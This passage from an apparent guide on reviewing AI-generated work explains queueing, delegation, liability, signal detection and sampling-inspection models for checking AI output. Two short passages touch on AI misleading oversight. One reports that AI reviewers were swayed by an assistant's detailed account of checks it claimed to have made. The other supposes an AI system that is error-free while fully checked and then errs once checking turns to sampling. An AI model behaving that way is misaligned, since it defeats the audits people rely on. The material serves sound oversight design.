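In one example, tasks arrive at the same rate but more of the drafts look risky. The team goes from being busy 50% of the time to 62%, and the threshold for review rises from 0.106 to 0.329. A draft with a 30% chance of error, which used to get about half an hour of review, now gets none. In this model, reviewers check less because each check delays more valuable work, not because they are careless or tired.

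Bartolucci and Vivo chose these parameters, so the results aren't measurements of any office. The thresholds are high partly because an escaped error in the example does only as much harm as delaying one task by four hours. The model also holds K fixed as the queue grows, even though an escaped error often comes back to the same team, whose time has become more valuable. If the whole loss were the team's own rework, θ would multiply both the cost of checking and the loss, and the threshold wouldn't move. Being busy is a reason to check less only if some of the loss falls on someone else, such as a client.

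The same authors show that AI can shorten the average task and still make people wait longer. In their example, a task takes about an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but in 15% of cases the review misses an error that later takes an average of 2.3 hours to fix. The average task time falls to 0.85 hours. However, a long task delays everything behind it, so the average wait depends on the square of the handling time, and a few long tasks matter more than many short ones. If one task arrives every two hours on average, the average wait before work starts on a task rises from 33 minutes to 42. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, waits are shorter with AI than by hand because the time saved outweighs the extra variation.

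These numbers are also chosen, and the effect is less alarming than it sounds, because a task that waits nine minutes longer also takes nine minutes less to do. In this example, AI adds at most about a minute and a half to the total time from arrival to completion, and often shortens it.

A team may also get more work than it can finish. Suppose 1.1 tasks arrive each hour and the team can do one hour of work per hour. With the same handling times, the team can keep up only if at least 61% of the tasks go through AI. At 1.2 tasks an hour, even sending all of them through AI isn't enough. A manager who leaves out rework would overestimate how much the team can handle, because she'd think an AI-assisted task takes 30 minutes when it takes 51.

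### When the reviewer doesn't pay for the error

In the search model, the reviewer weighs the whole loss, whoever bears it. If the reviewer bears only 60 of the 600 minutes because another department deals with most complaints, the reviewer's own threshold is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. A draft with a 10% chance of error then gets no check, although the company would want it checked for 12 minutes. The average total time lost per draft, including later losses, rises from 18 minutes to 60. A reviewer who bears less than the 10 minutes it takes to repair an error is better off never looking for one.

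*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies a similar conflict. In the paper, a worker chooses whether to do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the AI system without checking. The employer judges only the outcome.

In the paper's main example, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. A correct result is worth 14 units more than a wrong one to the worker and 26 units more to the employer, who also loses 0.3 units for each unit of effort the worker spends. Suppose a worker is bad at checking and would spend 2 units of effort doing the task by hand. By handing it to the AI system unchecked, the worker loses 1.4 units of expected benefit but saves 2 units of effort, and so hands it over. The employer loses 2.6 units of expected benefit and saves only 0.6.

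Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, because the worker knows exactly how good the AI system is. A small difference in the effort a worker needs for the task can also reverse the choice. Among people who are bad at checking, a worker who needs 1.3 units of effort does the whole task without AI, while one who needs 1.5 delegates all of it.

A better AI system can then make the employer worse off. Suppose the AI system improves from 65% to 70%, and a worker who is bad at checking needs 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand. The worker now hands the task to the AI system instead of doing it by hand, and the employer loses a net 1 unit. If the worker wrongly believes the AI system has improved, the employer loses 2.3 units. Huang and colleagues also fitted their model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays, which shows how to use the model but not whether it's right.

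Lawmakers face the same problem when they decide who pays for harm from an AI system's mistakes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as an architect, who chooses between a safe option and a riskier one that could harm other people. An AI system recommends one option, and the expert can pay to check whether the recommendation is a hallucination.

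Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskier option is worth 10 to the expert. Half the time it goes wrong, which does 30 worth of harm to other people and 2 to the expert's reputation. A check costs 1 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. If the expert has to pay for the harm, the formulas give three ranges:

- If the AI system is right less than 60% of the time, the expert ignores it and takes the safe option.
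- If it's right between 60% and 90% of the time, the expert checks any recommendation to take the risk.
- If it's right more than 90% of the time, the expert follows it unchecked.

If the AI developer has to pay for the loss, the expert never checks and follows every recommendation to take the risk, however unreliable the AI system is. If the expert has much more reputation at stake, they may either check even when society would be better off without the check or avoid using the AI system at all.

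Making the expert pay for harm also has a drawback, because the developer then spends nothing on accuracy. Customers in this model can't see that spending, so they won't pay more for it. De Chiara and colleagues therefore favour making the expert pay only when it's essential that the expert checks. They also consider a compromise in which the developer pays only if the expert checked. This gives both of them a reason to be careful, but it requires a court to be able to tell whether the expert checked.

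When a vendor promises to cover losses from its AI's output, the buyer's staff have less reason to check that output. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material that its AI software produced. Such a promise can also reassure buyers and give the vendor a reason to improve its product.

### What a manager could change

Each model supports different remedies. All of them follow from assumptions, and none of these papers tests a remedy on people at work.

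| Model | Remedies that follow from it | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Search (Lijo) | Make errors quicker to find; tell reviewers the measured error rate | Reviewers adjust their checking time to the risk |
| Queue (Bartolucci and Vivo) | Add reviewers or accept less work at busy times; record rework as part of each task | One team does both review and rework |
| Delegation (Huang and colleagues) | Train people to check; give them more of the benefit of success | Workers choose how to do the task, and the employer sees only the result |
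| Liability (De Chiara and colleagues) | Make the person who can check pay for errors, or have the vendor pay only after a check | Someone can prove that the check took place |

Training people to check usually costs less than making them faster at the task, according to Huang and colleagues, but they assume that equal improvements in either skill cost the same. Training can also backfire, because someone whose checking is only slightly better may start giving AI work that they used to do well themselves.

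Giving workers more of the benefit is expensive for what it achieves. In the main example, moving one unit per successful task from the employer to the worker changes the behavior of people who are bad at checking only if the task takes them between 1.4 and 1.5 units of effort, but the employer pays the extra unit to everyone else too.

A bonus for each error caught has a similar problem. If reviewers bear none of the loss, the bonus would have to equal the whole loss to make them check for as long as the company wants. In the search example, that's ten hours' pay per error. The bonus would also tempt reviewers to report errors that aren't there, so someone else would have to confirm each report.

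The models' predictions differ most on the effects of improving the AI system. In the search model, a better system saves checking time and leaves the number of escaped errors about the same. Huang and colleagues show that a better system can lead people to stop doing work that they did better themselves. De Chiara and colleagues show that, when the developer is liable, it can end checks that were still worthwhile. A manager who installs a better version should therefore find out both how often it is wrong and whether her staff have changed how they work.

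Requiring a set amount of checking may be simpler than paying for it. None of the four papers works out how well such a requirement would perform, and Huang and colleagues leave such rules to future research. A manager who requires 12 minutes per draft still needs some evidence that the reviewer spent them looking for errors, such as a note of which figures the reviewer compared with which records.

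## Signal detection theory applied to reviewers

The expected-loss and search models describe a reviewer by the detection rate, but a reviewer can raise that rate by flagging more items, without getting better at finding errors. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1940s for decisions based on noisy evidence, accounts for this. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

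### The four outcomes of a review

Suppose a team reads 1,000 client summaries, 50 of which contain an error that matters.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty summary (50) | 40 hits | 10 misses |
| Sound summary (950) | 95 false alarms | 855 correct rejections |

"Correct rejection" is a confusing name here, because the reviewer accepts the summary and rejects the idea that something is wrong with it.

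The team flagged 40 of the 50 faulty summaries, a hit rate of 80%, and 95 of the 950 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. A manager needs both rates, because a reviewer who flagged all 1,000 summaries would have a hit rate of 100% but wouldn't help separate the faulty ones from the sound ones. Accuracy, the share of all summaries judged correctly, can't replace the two rates. This team's accuracy is 89.5%, but someone who passed everything unread would score 95%, because 950 of the 1,000 summaries are sound.

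### Sensitivity and criterion

In signal detection theory, reading an item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it's faulty, such as a balance that looks too high. Sound items sometimes look suspicious and faulty ones sometimes look fine, so the amount of evidence varies within each group. The standard version assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in both groups, with the same spread but a higher average for faulty items.

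Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The reviewer flags every item whose evidence is above a cut-off. The criterion is the position of that cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the centres.

Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but a manager can work out both numbers from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. This takes a function called z, which turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 80% of the curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its centre, so z(80%) is 0.84. Similarly, z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. In Excel the function is NORM.S.INV. The formulas, which follow from those in Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, are

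- sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For the team above, sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and the criterion is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. A positive criterion means the reviewer leans towards passing items, and a negative one means they lean towards flagging them.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
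| 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |

Three of these reviewers catch 90% of errors, but one of them does so by flagging 90% of all items at random. The reviewer with 20% false alarms can tell faulty items from sound ones exactly as well as the team can, but is more willing to report a fault.

A reviewer's hit rate can fall over time because sensitivity has fallen or because the reviewer has started to demand more evidence before flagging an item. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this point in *Beyond detection rate* about people who watch for rare events over long periods. False alarms help to separate the two explanations, because they become more common when sensitivity falls and less common when the reviewer demands more evidence. But this only works if there are enough false alarms to count. With 100 sound items,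 a manager can't reliably tell a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, even though at a hit rate of 62% the first implies a sensitivity of 2.6 and the second implies 3.4.

AI reviewers have the same two properties. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of them wrong. Some recommendations came with a written account of the checks an AI assistant claimed to have made. When the customer reviews supplied as evidence didn't name the restaurant they described, a detailed account reduced the AI reviewers' accuracy from 80% to 70%. They still caught practically every error, but their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60% because they had become more inclined to flag recommendations as wrong. Their exact sensitivities are uncertain, because z(100%) is infinite and the calculation needs a correction when reviewers catch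 every error.

### Where to set the cut-off

Suppose a reviewer has read an item and has to decide whether to flag it. As in the break-even rule, a false alarm wastes F, and a missed error costs L − R more than a caught one. So the reviewer should flag the item when the odds that it's faulty are better than F to L − R. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is odds of 1 to 20, or a probability of 4.8%.

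Those odds depend on how common errors are as well as on what the reviewer saw. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading are the odds before reading multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is in a faulty item than in a sound one. The reviewer should therefore flag an item when its likelihood ratio is above

β = (1 − p)/p × F/(L − R)

and with two equal bell curves, the best criterion is ln(β)/d′.

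At an error rate of 10%, the odds of a fault are 1 to 9 before the reviewer reads the item. That is already above the threshold of 1 to 20, so they should flag the item unless reading it reassures them. At an error rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, and they should flag the item only if what they see is at least about five times as likely in a faulty item as in a sound one.

The hit rate is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below d′/2 minus the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share below −d′/2 minus the criterion. Sensitivity (d′) is fixed at 2.12 in the following results.

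| | Error rate 10% | Error rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.45 | 4.95 |
| Best criterion | −0.38 | 0.75 |
| Hit rate | 92% | 62% |
| False-alarm rate | 25% | 3% |
| Missed errors per 1,000 items | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| False alarms per 1,000 items | 222 | 34 |

### A rational reason to miss rare errors

If an AI system improves this much, we should expect its reviewer to miss 38% of its errors, up from 8%. An auditor who looked only at the hit rate would probably conclude that the reviewer had become careless, even though the reviewer can detect errors as well as before.

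With the old criterion, the reviewer would have missed fewer than one error per 1,000 items but raised 244 false alarms. If each false alarm counts as one unit of loss and each miss as 20, the total loss is 259 units, compared with 110 at the new criterion. Passing everything unread would give a loss of 200, so reviewing with the old criterion would be worse than not reviewing at all.

The AI system makes a tenth as many errors, but the number of missed errors falls by only half. Lijo's search model also predicts that missed errors fall by a smaller proportion than the AI system's errors, but in that model the reason is that reviewers stop looking sooner. Both effects could occur in the same office.

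This argument is derived from theory, and the evidence that people behave this way comes from other tasks. Earlier research reviewed by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* attributes the low-prevalence effect in visual search mainly to a shift in criterion. But people usually shift it less than they should. Meyer and Kuchar cite studies that found this in factory inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection, and *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports it in all five of its conditions. A reviewer who moved the criterion only halfway would still catch 81% of errors, with 11% false alarms, at a cost of 143 units. If a real reviewer's hit rate dropped all the way to 62%, a manager could reasonably suspect that something else was also wrong.

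The defence also requires the reviewer to weigh misses and false alarms as the company does, an assumption Meyer and Kuchar list. Suppose the error rate is still 10%, but the reviewer hears complaints about every false alarm and seldom hears about a miss, so a miss feels only twice as bad as a false alarm. By that weighting, the reviewer does best with a 64% hit rate and 4% false alarms. That's almost the same record as the sensible reviewer of the better AI system, but here it costs the company money. The manager can't distinguish the two reviewers by their hits and false alarms alone, because she also needs to know the error rate.

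### What the manager gets for the price of a check

The break-even rule treats a check's detection rate, d, and false-alarm rate, f, as fixed. In signal detection theory, both rates rise or fall together when the reviewer's criterion changes, so whether a check is worth buying depends partly on that criterion.

Suppose a false alarm costs $100 and a missed error costs $2,000 more than a caught one. With the best criterion, a check saves an average of $163 per item at the old AI system's error rate of 10%, but only $9 at the new system's rate of 1%. These figures exclude the reviewer's time. If that time costs $20 per item, checking saves the company a net $143 per item with the old system and loses $11 per item with the new one.

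The error rate fell tenfold, but the value of a check fell eighteenfold because some of the evidence that used to justify a flag no longer does. If the reviewer keeps the old criterion at the new error rate, checking loses about $6 per item, even if the reviewer's time is free.

So a manager who measures d and f on one version of an AI system shouldn't assume that they hold for the next. Her reviewers need to know both the measured error rate and how bad each kind of mistake is to choose a sensible criterion.

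### Remedies that raise sensitivity and remedies that move the criterion

Links to sources, automatic tests, training and extra time can raise sensitivity, because they help a reviewer tell faulty items from sound ones. Warnings, penalties for missed errors and quotas for flagging mostly move the criterion.

Suppose the error rate is 1%, and the manager wants the reviewer to catch 83% of errors instead of 62%. A stern warning could achieve this, but with sensitivity still at 2.12, false alarms would rise from 34 to 123 per 1,000 items, and the total cost of the reviewer's mistakes would rise from 110 units to 156. If source links raised sensitivity to 3.0, the reviewer could catch the same 83% with 21 false alarms, at a cost of 54 units plus the cost of the links.

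A warning is the right remedy when the reviewer's criterion is wrong, for instance because the reviewer greatly underestimates the error rate. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction for AI reviewers, where low sensitivity calls for a more capable model and a bad criterion calls for adjusting how much doubt leads the model to reject work. They calculate that the extra suspicion in their experiment would be worthwhile only if a missed error did about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. But half of the recommendations in their experiment were wrong. If the error rate were 5% and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a miss would have to do about 285 times as much harm as a false alarm.

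Quotas inherently have this problem because they set the number of flags regardless of the number of errors. If 1% of items are faulty and the team has to flag 10%, at least nine flags in ten will be false alarms.

Some remedies change both reviewers' sensitivity and their readiness to flag errors. A penalty might also make reviewers read more slowly, which could raise sensitivity, and training on mostly faulty examples might also teach them to expect faults everywhere. To find out, a manager can have reviewers check items whose errors she already knows, before and after the change. If the hit rate rises and the false alarm rate doesn't, sensitivity has improved. If both rise, she has to calculate sensitivity from the two rates to see whether it changed.

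### A person who monitors an alarm

Many offices now use an automatic checker to flag suspicious drafts for a person to read. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the same arrangement in automated factories, aircraft cockpits and power-plant control rooms. They treated the person and the alarm as two detectors with partly correlated noise, meaning that the same misleading evidence can cause both to make errors.

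Designers usually choose the setting that gives an alarm, on its own, the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this isn't the best setting for the alarm and the person using it together, because their combined performance depends heavily on how the person monitors. They argued that designers could greatly improve the whole system by adjusting the alarm to the person's workload.

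An invented example shows why workload matters. An AI checker with a sensitivity of 1.8 screens 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty, and the staff have time to read 160. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best setting for the checker alone flags 91 faulty drafts and 290 sound ones. The staff can't read all 381, so they pick 160 at random, about 38 of which are faulty. A stricter setting flags only 70 faulty drafts and 90 sound ones, but the staff can read them all, so they see 70 faulty drafts instead of 38.

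Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore an alarm, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. But in their own experiments with student pilots, an alarm that gave four false alarms for every miss improved the pilots' accuracy and flying, even though it made them less willing to act on it. More than half of the aircraft in the test were on a collision course, however, and about 72% of the alarms were true. At an error rate of 1%, most alarms on AI drafts would be false, so the cockpit result may not carry over.

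A reviewer with time to read everything should use two criteria, one for drafts that the checker flags and a stricter one for drafts that it passes. Meyer and Kuchar calculated how much this can achieve if the person and the alarm use independent evidence:

| Person's sensitivity | Alarm's sensitivity | Best combined sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.06 |

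Combining a person with an AI checker gains little unless the two are about equally good. If an alarm is twice as sensitive as the person, the person adds almost nothing. These gains are upper limits, because an AI checker and a human may well overlook the same errors. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people gave too much weight to poor aids and too little to good ones, which can make the pair perform worse than its better member would alone.

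### Long documents with several kinds of error

These calculations all assume that evidence of a fault lies on a single scale, that the two curves are normal and equally wide, that items are independent, that the reviewer's criterion stays the same during the review, and that someone knows which items were faulty. These assumptions are close enough to true for a payment amount on an invoice, but most of them fail for a forty-page report with a wrong total, a misattributed quotation and a missing risk.

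Evidence of a wrong total has little in common with evidence of a missing risk, so a reviewer may be very good at finding one and poor at finding the other. Suppose their sensitivity is 3.0 for obvious errors and 1.0 for hidden ones, and the two are equally common. The evidence for faulty items then varies more than the evidence for sound ones, so its curve is wider. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the reviewer catches 67% of errors, and the formula gives a sensitivity of 1.73. If they become stricter and raise only 1% false alarms, they catch 42%, and the formula gives 2.13, even though their ability to detect errors hasn't changed.

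Errors within a report also aren't independent, since one wrong figure can cause errors in five later tables. A reviewer who finds the first error may read the rest more suspiciously, which shifts the criterion partway through the review.

Signal detection theory is also hard to apply when it isn't clear what counts as an error. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) explains that the standard theory divides the world into two categories that don't overlap. That works for a total, which is either right or wrong, but two competent managers could disagree about whether leaving out a particular risk was an error.

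Even counting hits and false alarms is difficult for a long report. If the whole report is one item, a reviewer who finds one of its five errors scores a hit despite missing the other four. Longer reports also produce more false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly flags 3% of sound passages will flag something in 60% of error-free 30-passage reports. Scoring each passage separately avoids both problems, but it can't count a risk the report failed to mention, because there's no passage to flag.

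In *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, Son and Bolton (2025) scored explanations of film recommendations, in which a statement could be wrong about the film or about the viewer's tastes. To combine the two kinds of error, they tried a strict rule, which counted a statement as wrong if either part was wrong, and a lenient rule, which counted it as right if either part was right. They noted that little earlier work could guide the choice.

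Most managers are probably better off measuring each type of error separately. The advisory firm could calculate one sensitivity for wrong balances and another for misspelt names, because someone can look up the correct balances and names. To check whether summaries leave out what the client was worried about, it could ask a second adviser to read a few and list what's missing. That would give a rough detection rate but no false-alarm rate, so the firm couldn't calculate a sensitivity for omissions.

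## Sampling to learn the error rate

The advisory firm's 5% error rate has been an assumption so far. To measure the actual rate, the manager needs someone to read summaries carefully.

### What a run of clean audits shows

Suppose an auditor picks k summaries at random and finds nothing wrong with any of them. The error rate may still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If the true rate is p, the chance that all k summaries are sound is (1 − p)^k. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^k equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate:

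p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If k audits find no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. At that confidence level, 50 clean audits rule out error rates above 5.8%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299. At 12 minutes each, 299 audits would use up the team's review time for three weeks.

The result means that if the error rate were above 1%, fewer than one sample in 20 would come out clean. It doesn't mean there's a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. Lijo uses the bound to work out how many clean audits a manager needs before she can justify stopping review altogether. In his example, checking isn't worthwhile when the error rate is below p†, which is 0.85%, so she needs 352 clean audits.

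A good AI system will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit the manager is trying to certify, there's only a 22% chance that 299 audits will all be clean. She can allow one error, but then she needs 473 audits. She has to choose between these plans in advance, because if she restarts the count after each error, even a bad system will eventually produce 299 clean summaries in a row.

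A benchmark score can't replace these audits, however many questions the benchmark has. If a model answered 3,000 benchmark questions without a mistake, the upper limit on its error rate would be 0.1% for questions like those in the benchmark, but not for summaries of this firm's meeting notes. A good score is a reason to audit that model first. It could also justify a shorter audit if scores had closely tracked the firm's error rates in the past, but the manager would need earlier audits to know that.

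### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Often the manager only wants to know whether this week's batch is good enough to send. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out how to protect a buyer from bad batches with as little inspection as possible. In a simple plan of this kind, the manager reads 50 items and accepts the batch if at most one is faulty.

Suppose a manager checks 50 randomly chosen items from a large batch and passes the batch if at most one is faulty. If 1% of the batch is faulty, the chance of finding no faulty items is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, and the chance of finding exactly one is 30.6%, so the batch passes 91% of the time. If 5% is faulty, the two chances are 7.7% and 20.2%, so the batch passes 28% of the time.

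That's a fairly weak filter, since it lets through more than a quarter of the batches with 5% errors. Reading 200 items and allowing five faults would pass 98% of the batches with 1% errors and only 6% of those with 5%, but it would take 40 hours.

The manager also has to decide what to do with a rejected batch. Factories traditionally inspect all of it. If the advisory firm did this at a 5% error rate, its staff would read an average of 374 summaries a week, which would take about 75 hours when they have only 20. The firm would need a response that takes less time, such as correcting the instructions to the AI system and generating the batch again.

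### Dodge's plan for continuous work

AI-generated work often arrives continuously, with no natural batches. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan that Harold Dodge published in 1943 for production lines with the same continuous flow. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are sound, and then checks only a fraction of them. If one of those is faulty, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

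Suppose the firm checks every summary until 50 in a row are sound, and then checks a random tenth. At an error rate of 5%, it takes an average of 240 summaries to get 50 sound ones in a row. The staff then sample from an average of 200 summaries, reading 20 of them, before they find a fault. They therefore read 260 out of every 440 summaries, or 59%.

The table compares this with the 50-item batch plan. It assumes that readers find and fix every error in the items they read, and read rejected batches in full.

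| True error rate | Batch plan: read per 500 | Batch plan: still faulty | Dodge's plan: read per 500 | Dodge's plan: still faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 0.8% | 78 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 169 | 1.3% | 117 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 374 | 1.3% | 295 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 485 | 0.3% | 478 | 0.4% |

Both plans let through the most errors at moderate error rates, because a very bad AI system soon triggers full checking. With Dodge's plan, the share of outgoing summaries that are faulty peaks at about 2.2%. Engineers call this peak the average outgoing quality limit. The firm's readers could keep up with the plan only if the AI system's error rate was about 1.6% or lower.

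Dodge's limit requires the process to be in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this to mean that every item has the same probability of being faulty, independent of the others. An AI system does not meet this definition if it repeats one mistake in every summary of a certain type, or if its provider updates it.

Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit on the error rate without statistical control, but that limit can be much higher. For example, an AI system could make no mistakes while staff check everything, then get every summary wrong once they start sampling. After 50 sound summaries, an average of nine faulty ones would go out before a reader caught the tenth, so 15% of the work would be faulty. An update installed just after full checking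 ended could have a similar effect for a while.

### Deming's objection to sampling

Deming's all-or-none rule counts against both plans when the work is stable. But a company can apply the rule only if it knows its error rate and knows the rate is stable, and it learns both by sampling. Suppose the company that writes price quotes thinks its AI system is equally likely to get 1% or 10% of them wrong. Its review threshold is 3.0%, so it should check nothing if the rate is 1% and everything if it's 10%. If it has to decide now, its best choice is to check everything, at an average cost of $38.43 per quote, including the cost of errors that reviewers miss.

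It could instead check 50 quotes first and stop checking only if reviewers found no errors. The average cost then falls to $34.34, even though reviewers catch only 70% of errors. The 50 checks cost $1,000 and save about $41,000 over the next 10,000 quotes.

Deming's argument is therefore a good reason not to use a sample to catch errors in stable work, but a sample is still worth taking to measure the error rate. A company that has stopped routine checking should keep reading a small random sample, because the error rate may change.

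### Buying evidence one item at a time

The plans so far use only human readers, but an AI checker may provide some of the evidence more cheaply. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider a company that wants to know whether its AI system's error rate is, say, 10% or 20%. For each item, the company can pay for an AI score, a human verdict, or a score followed by a verdict. Their method, SCALE, updates the odds between the two rates after each purchase and stops when the evidence is strong enough.

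When a human finds a fault, the odds that the error rate is 20% rather than 10% double, because faults are twice as common at the higher rate. A flag from an AI checker that is right 80% of the time raises those odds by only 23%, because the checker would flag 32% of items at the higher rate and 26% at the lower one. By the paper's measure of information, the company learns more than five times as much when it asks a human about an item the checker flagged as when it asks about one the checker passed.

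Ham and colleagues prove that SCALE keeps the chance of a wrong conclusion within chosen limits at any sample size, and that no other valid method costs much less when those limits are very strict. In simulations, SCALE cost 36% less than using only humans or only AI, whichever was cheaper, when a human verdict cost ten times as much as an AI score. It saved nothing when a verdict cost twice as much as a score, and practically nothing when it cost 50 times as much.

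The proofs assume that items are independent and that human verdicts are always right. The company also needs to know how often the AI checker errs. If it doesn't know this, it has to pay for a pilot in which both the checker and a human judge the same items.

A manager may also have to choose between reviewers. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) derives a rule for when she has enough evidence to choose. Suppose two reviewers have each answered the same 100 questions and they disagree on 12. An expert works out the right answer to eight of the 12, and one reviewer has five more correct answers than the other. The reviewer who is behind can gain at most four from the remaining questions, so the manager can stop. She doesn't need the expert to check the 88 questions the reviewers agreed on.

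Bui and Mai prove that this test is exact for the batch in question, and they tried it on saved answers from AI reviewers. On 700 multiple-choice questions, finding a procedure within one percentage point of the best took 223 expert answers on average, compared with 599 when the questions were taken in random order. Starting with the disagreements took 250, so this simple rule achieves most of the saving.

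This kind of audit doesn't measure the error rate, though. In one of Bui and Mai's tests, two procedures for choosing which figure to publish in 48 reports on Singapore's electricity demand disagreed five times. Checking those five was enough to prove that both procedures got the same number right. When Bui and Mai recomputed all 48 figures, that number was only eight. A manager who stopped after five checks would correctly conclude that it didn't matter which procedure she used, but she wouldn't learn that either one would get five reports in six wrong.

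Reviewers can also agree because they share a bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, calculate how this affects repeated checks. Suppose a label, such as "supported by the source", has an 80% chance of being right, and there's a 30% chance that a bias affects everyone who reviews it. Without the bias, reviewers approve 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. With it, they approve nearly all right labels and 80% of wrong ones.

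If 16 of 20 reviewers approve the label, someone who treats their judgements as independent will calculate odds of 67 million to one in favour of the label being right. Someone who allows for the bias will calculate a probability of only about 90%, and more approvals at the same rate won't raise it. The company needs a different kind of evidence, such as a new label from someone who hasn't seen the old one, or a ruling from an arbitrator who looks up the source independently.

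Yang and colleagues prove that a checker who ignores a strong enough shared bias becomes increasingly confident in a wrong label. In calculations from their own model, their method reduced the expected loss by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked bias and correctness separately. In a test on 40 factual claims, with AI models in every reviewing role, the method made no errors. Four of the alternatives also made none, and one that fixed the order of checks in advance had exactly the same cost. With no errors in 40 claims, the upper limit on the error rate is still 7.2%. When the penalties for errors and unresolved cases were lower, the method's cost was 19% higher than that of the version that tracked bias and correctness separately.

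When a follow-up AI judgement agrees with the first, that agreement can be worthless as evidence that the first was correct. In a dataset of deliberately misleading comparisons between AI answers, follow-up judgements supported 68.8% of the correct initial choices and 68.5% of the wrong ones.

### What can make an audit misleading

An update to the AI system can make earlier audits irrelevant, and routine sampling may be slow to detect the change. Suppose an update raises the advisory firm's error rate from 1% to 4%, and an auditor reads 20 random summaries a week. About 20 of the week's 500 summaries would be faulty, but there's a 44% chance that the first week's sample would include none of them. Finding a single error wouldn't prove much, because even at the old rate the auditor would find at least one in 18% of weeks. It's safer to return to full checking after any known update, as Dodge's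 inspector does after a fault, and to ask the provider for notice of changes.

The error rate can also change even if the AI system stays the same. Suppose the system gets 0.5% of routine summaries wrong and 5% of complicated ones. If a tenth of the summaries are complicated, the overall error rate is just under 1%. If the firm takes on wealthier clients and that share rises to 40%, the overall rate rises to 2.3%. An auditor who records results separately for each type can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. But to certify each type at 1%, the auditor would need 299 clean audits of each, and the complicated summaries would almost certainly fail.

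Auditors miss some errors. If they catch 80%, then 299 clean audits certify only that the error rate is below 1.25%, and certifying that it is below 1% takes 373. A batch with 5% errors passes the 50-item plan 40% of the time instead of 28%. Dodge's 2.2% limit also no longer holds, because at an error rate of 20% even full checking would leave 4% of the summaries faulty. Auditors can also flag sound summaries by mistake. If they do this 1% of the time, a perfect AI system has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 audits with no reported errors, so someone else should confirm each reported error.

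Finally, auditing only the summaries that look suspicious can give a misleading error rate. Ham and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem, called verification bias, which arises when a first screening decides which cases get the definitive test. Suppose an AI checker flags 100 of the 500 summaries, and 17% of those are faulty, compared with 2% of the other 400. An auditor who reads only the flagged summaries will estimate an error rate of 17%. If the manager assumes that the rest are all sound, she'll get 3.4%. The true rate is 5%. To estimate it, the auditor has to read a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size (0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2%). The auditor can still read a larger share of the flagged summaries, as long as the sample includes some of the others.

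## Papers that turn the models into advice

Some authors go straight from theory to recommendations about how to organise review. Most of their papers are theoretical syntheses, so they contain no new data. A manager can still check how much support a recommendation has by finding the claim it depends on, looking up the source for that claim, and checking who or what the source studied. She can then mark the claim as derived, borrowed or measured.

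### Treating oversight as signal detection

Langer and colleagues want regulators and researchers to judge human oversight of AI by how reliably people detect errors. They recommend assessing sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from correct outputs, separately from the readiness to report errors. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

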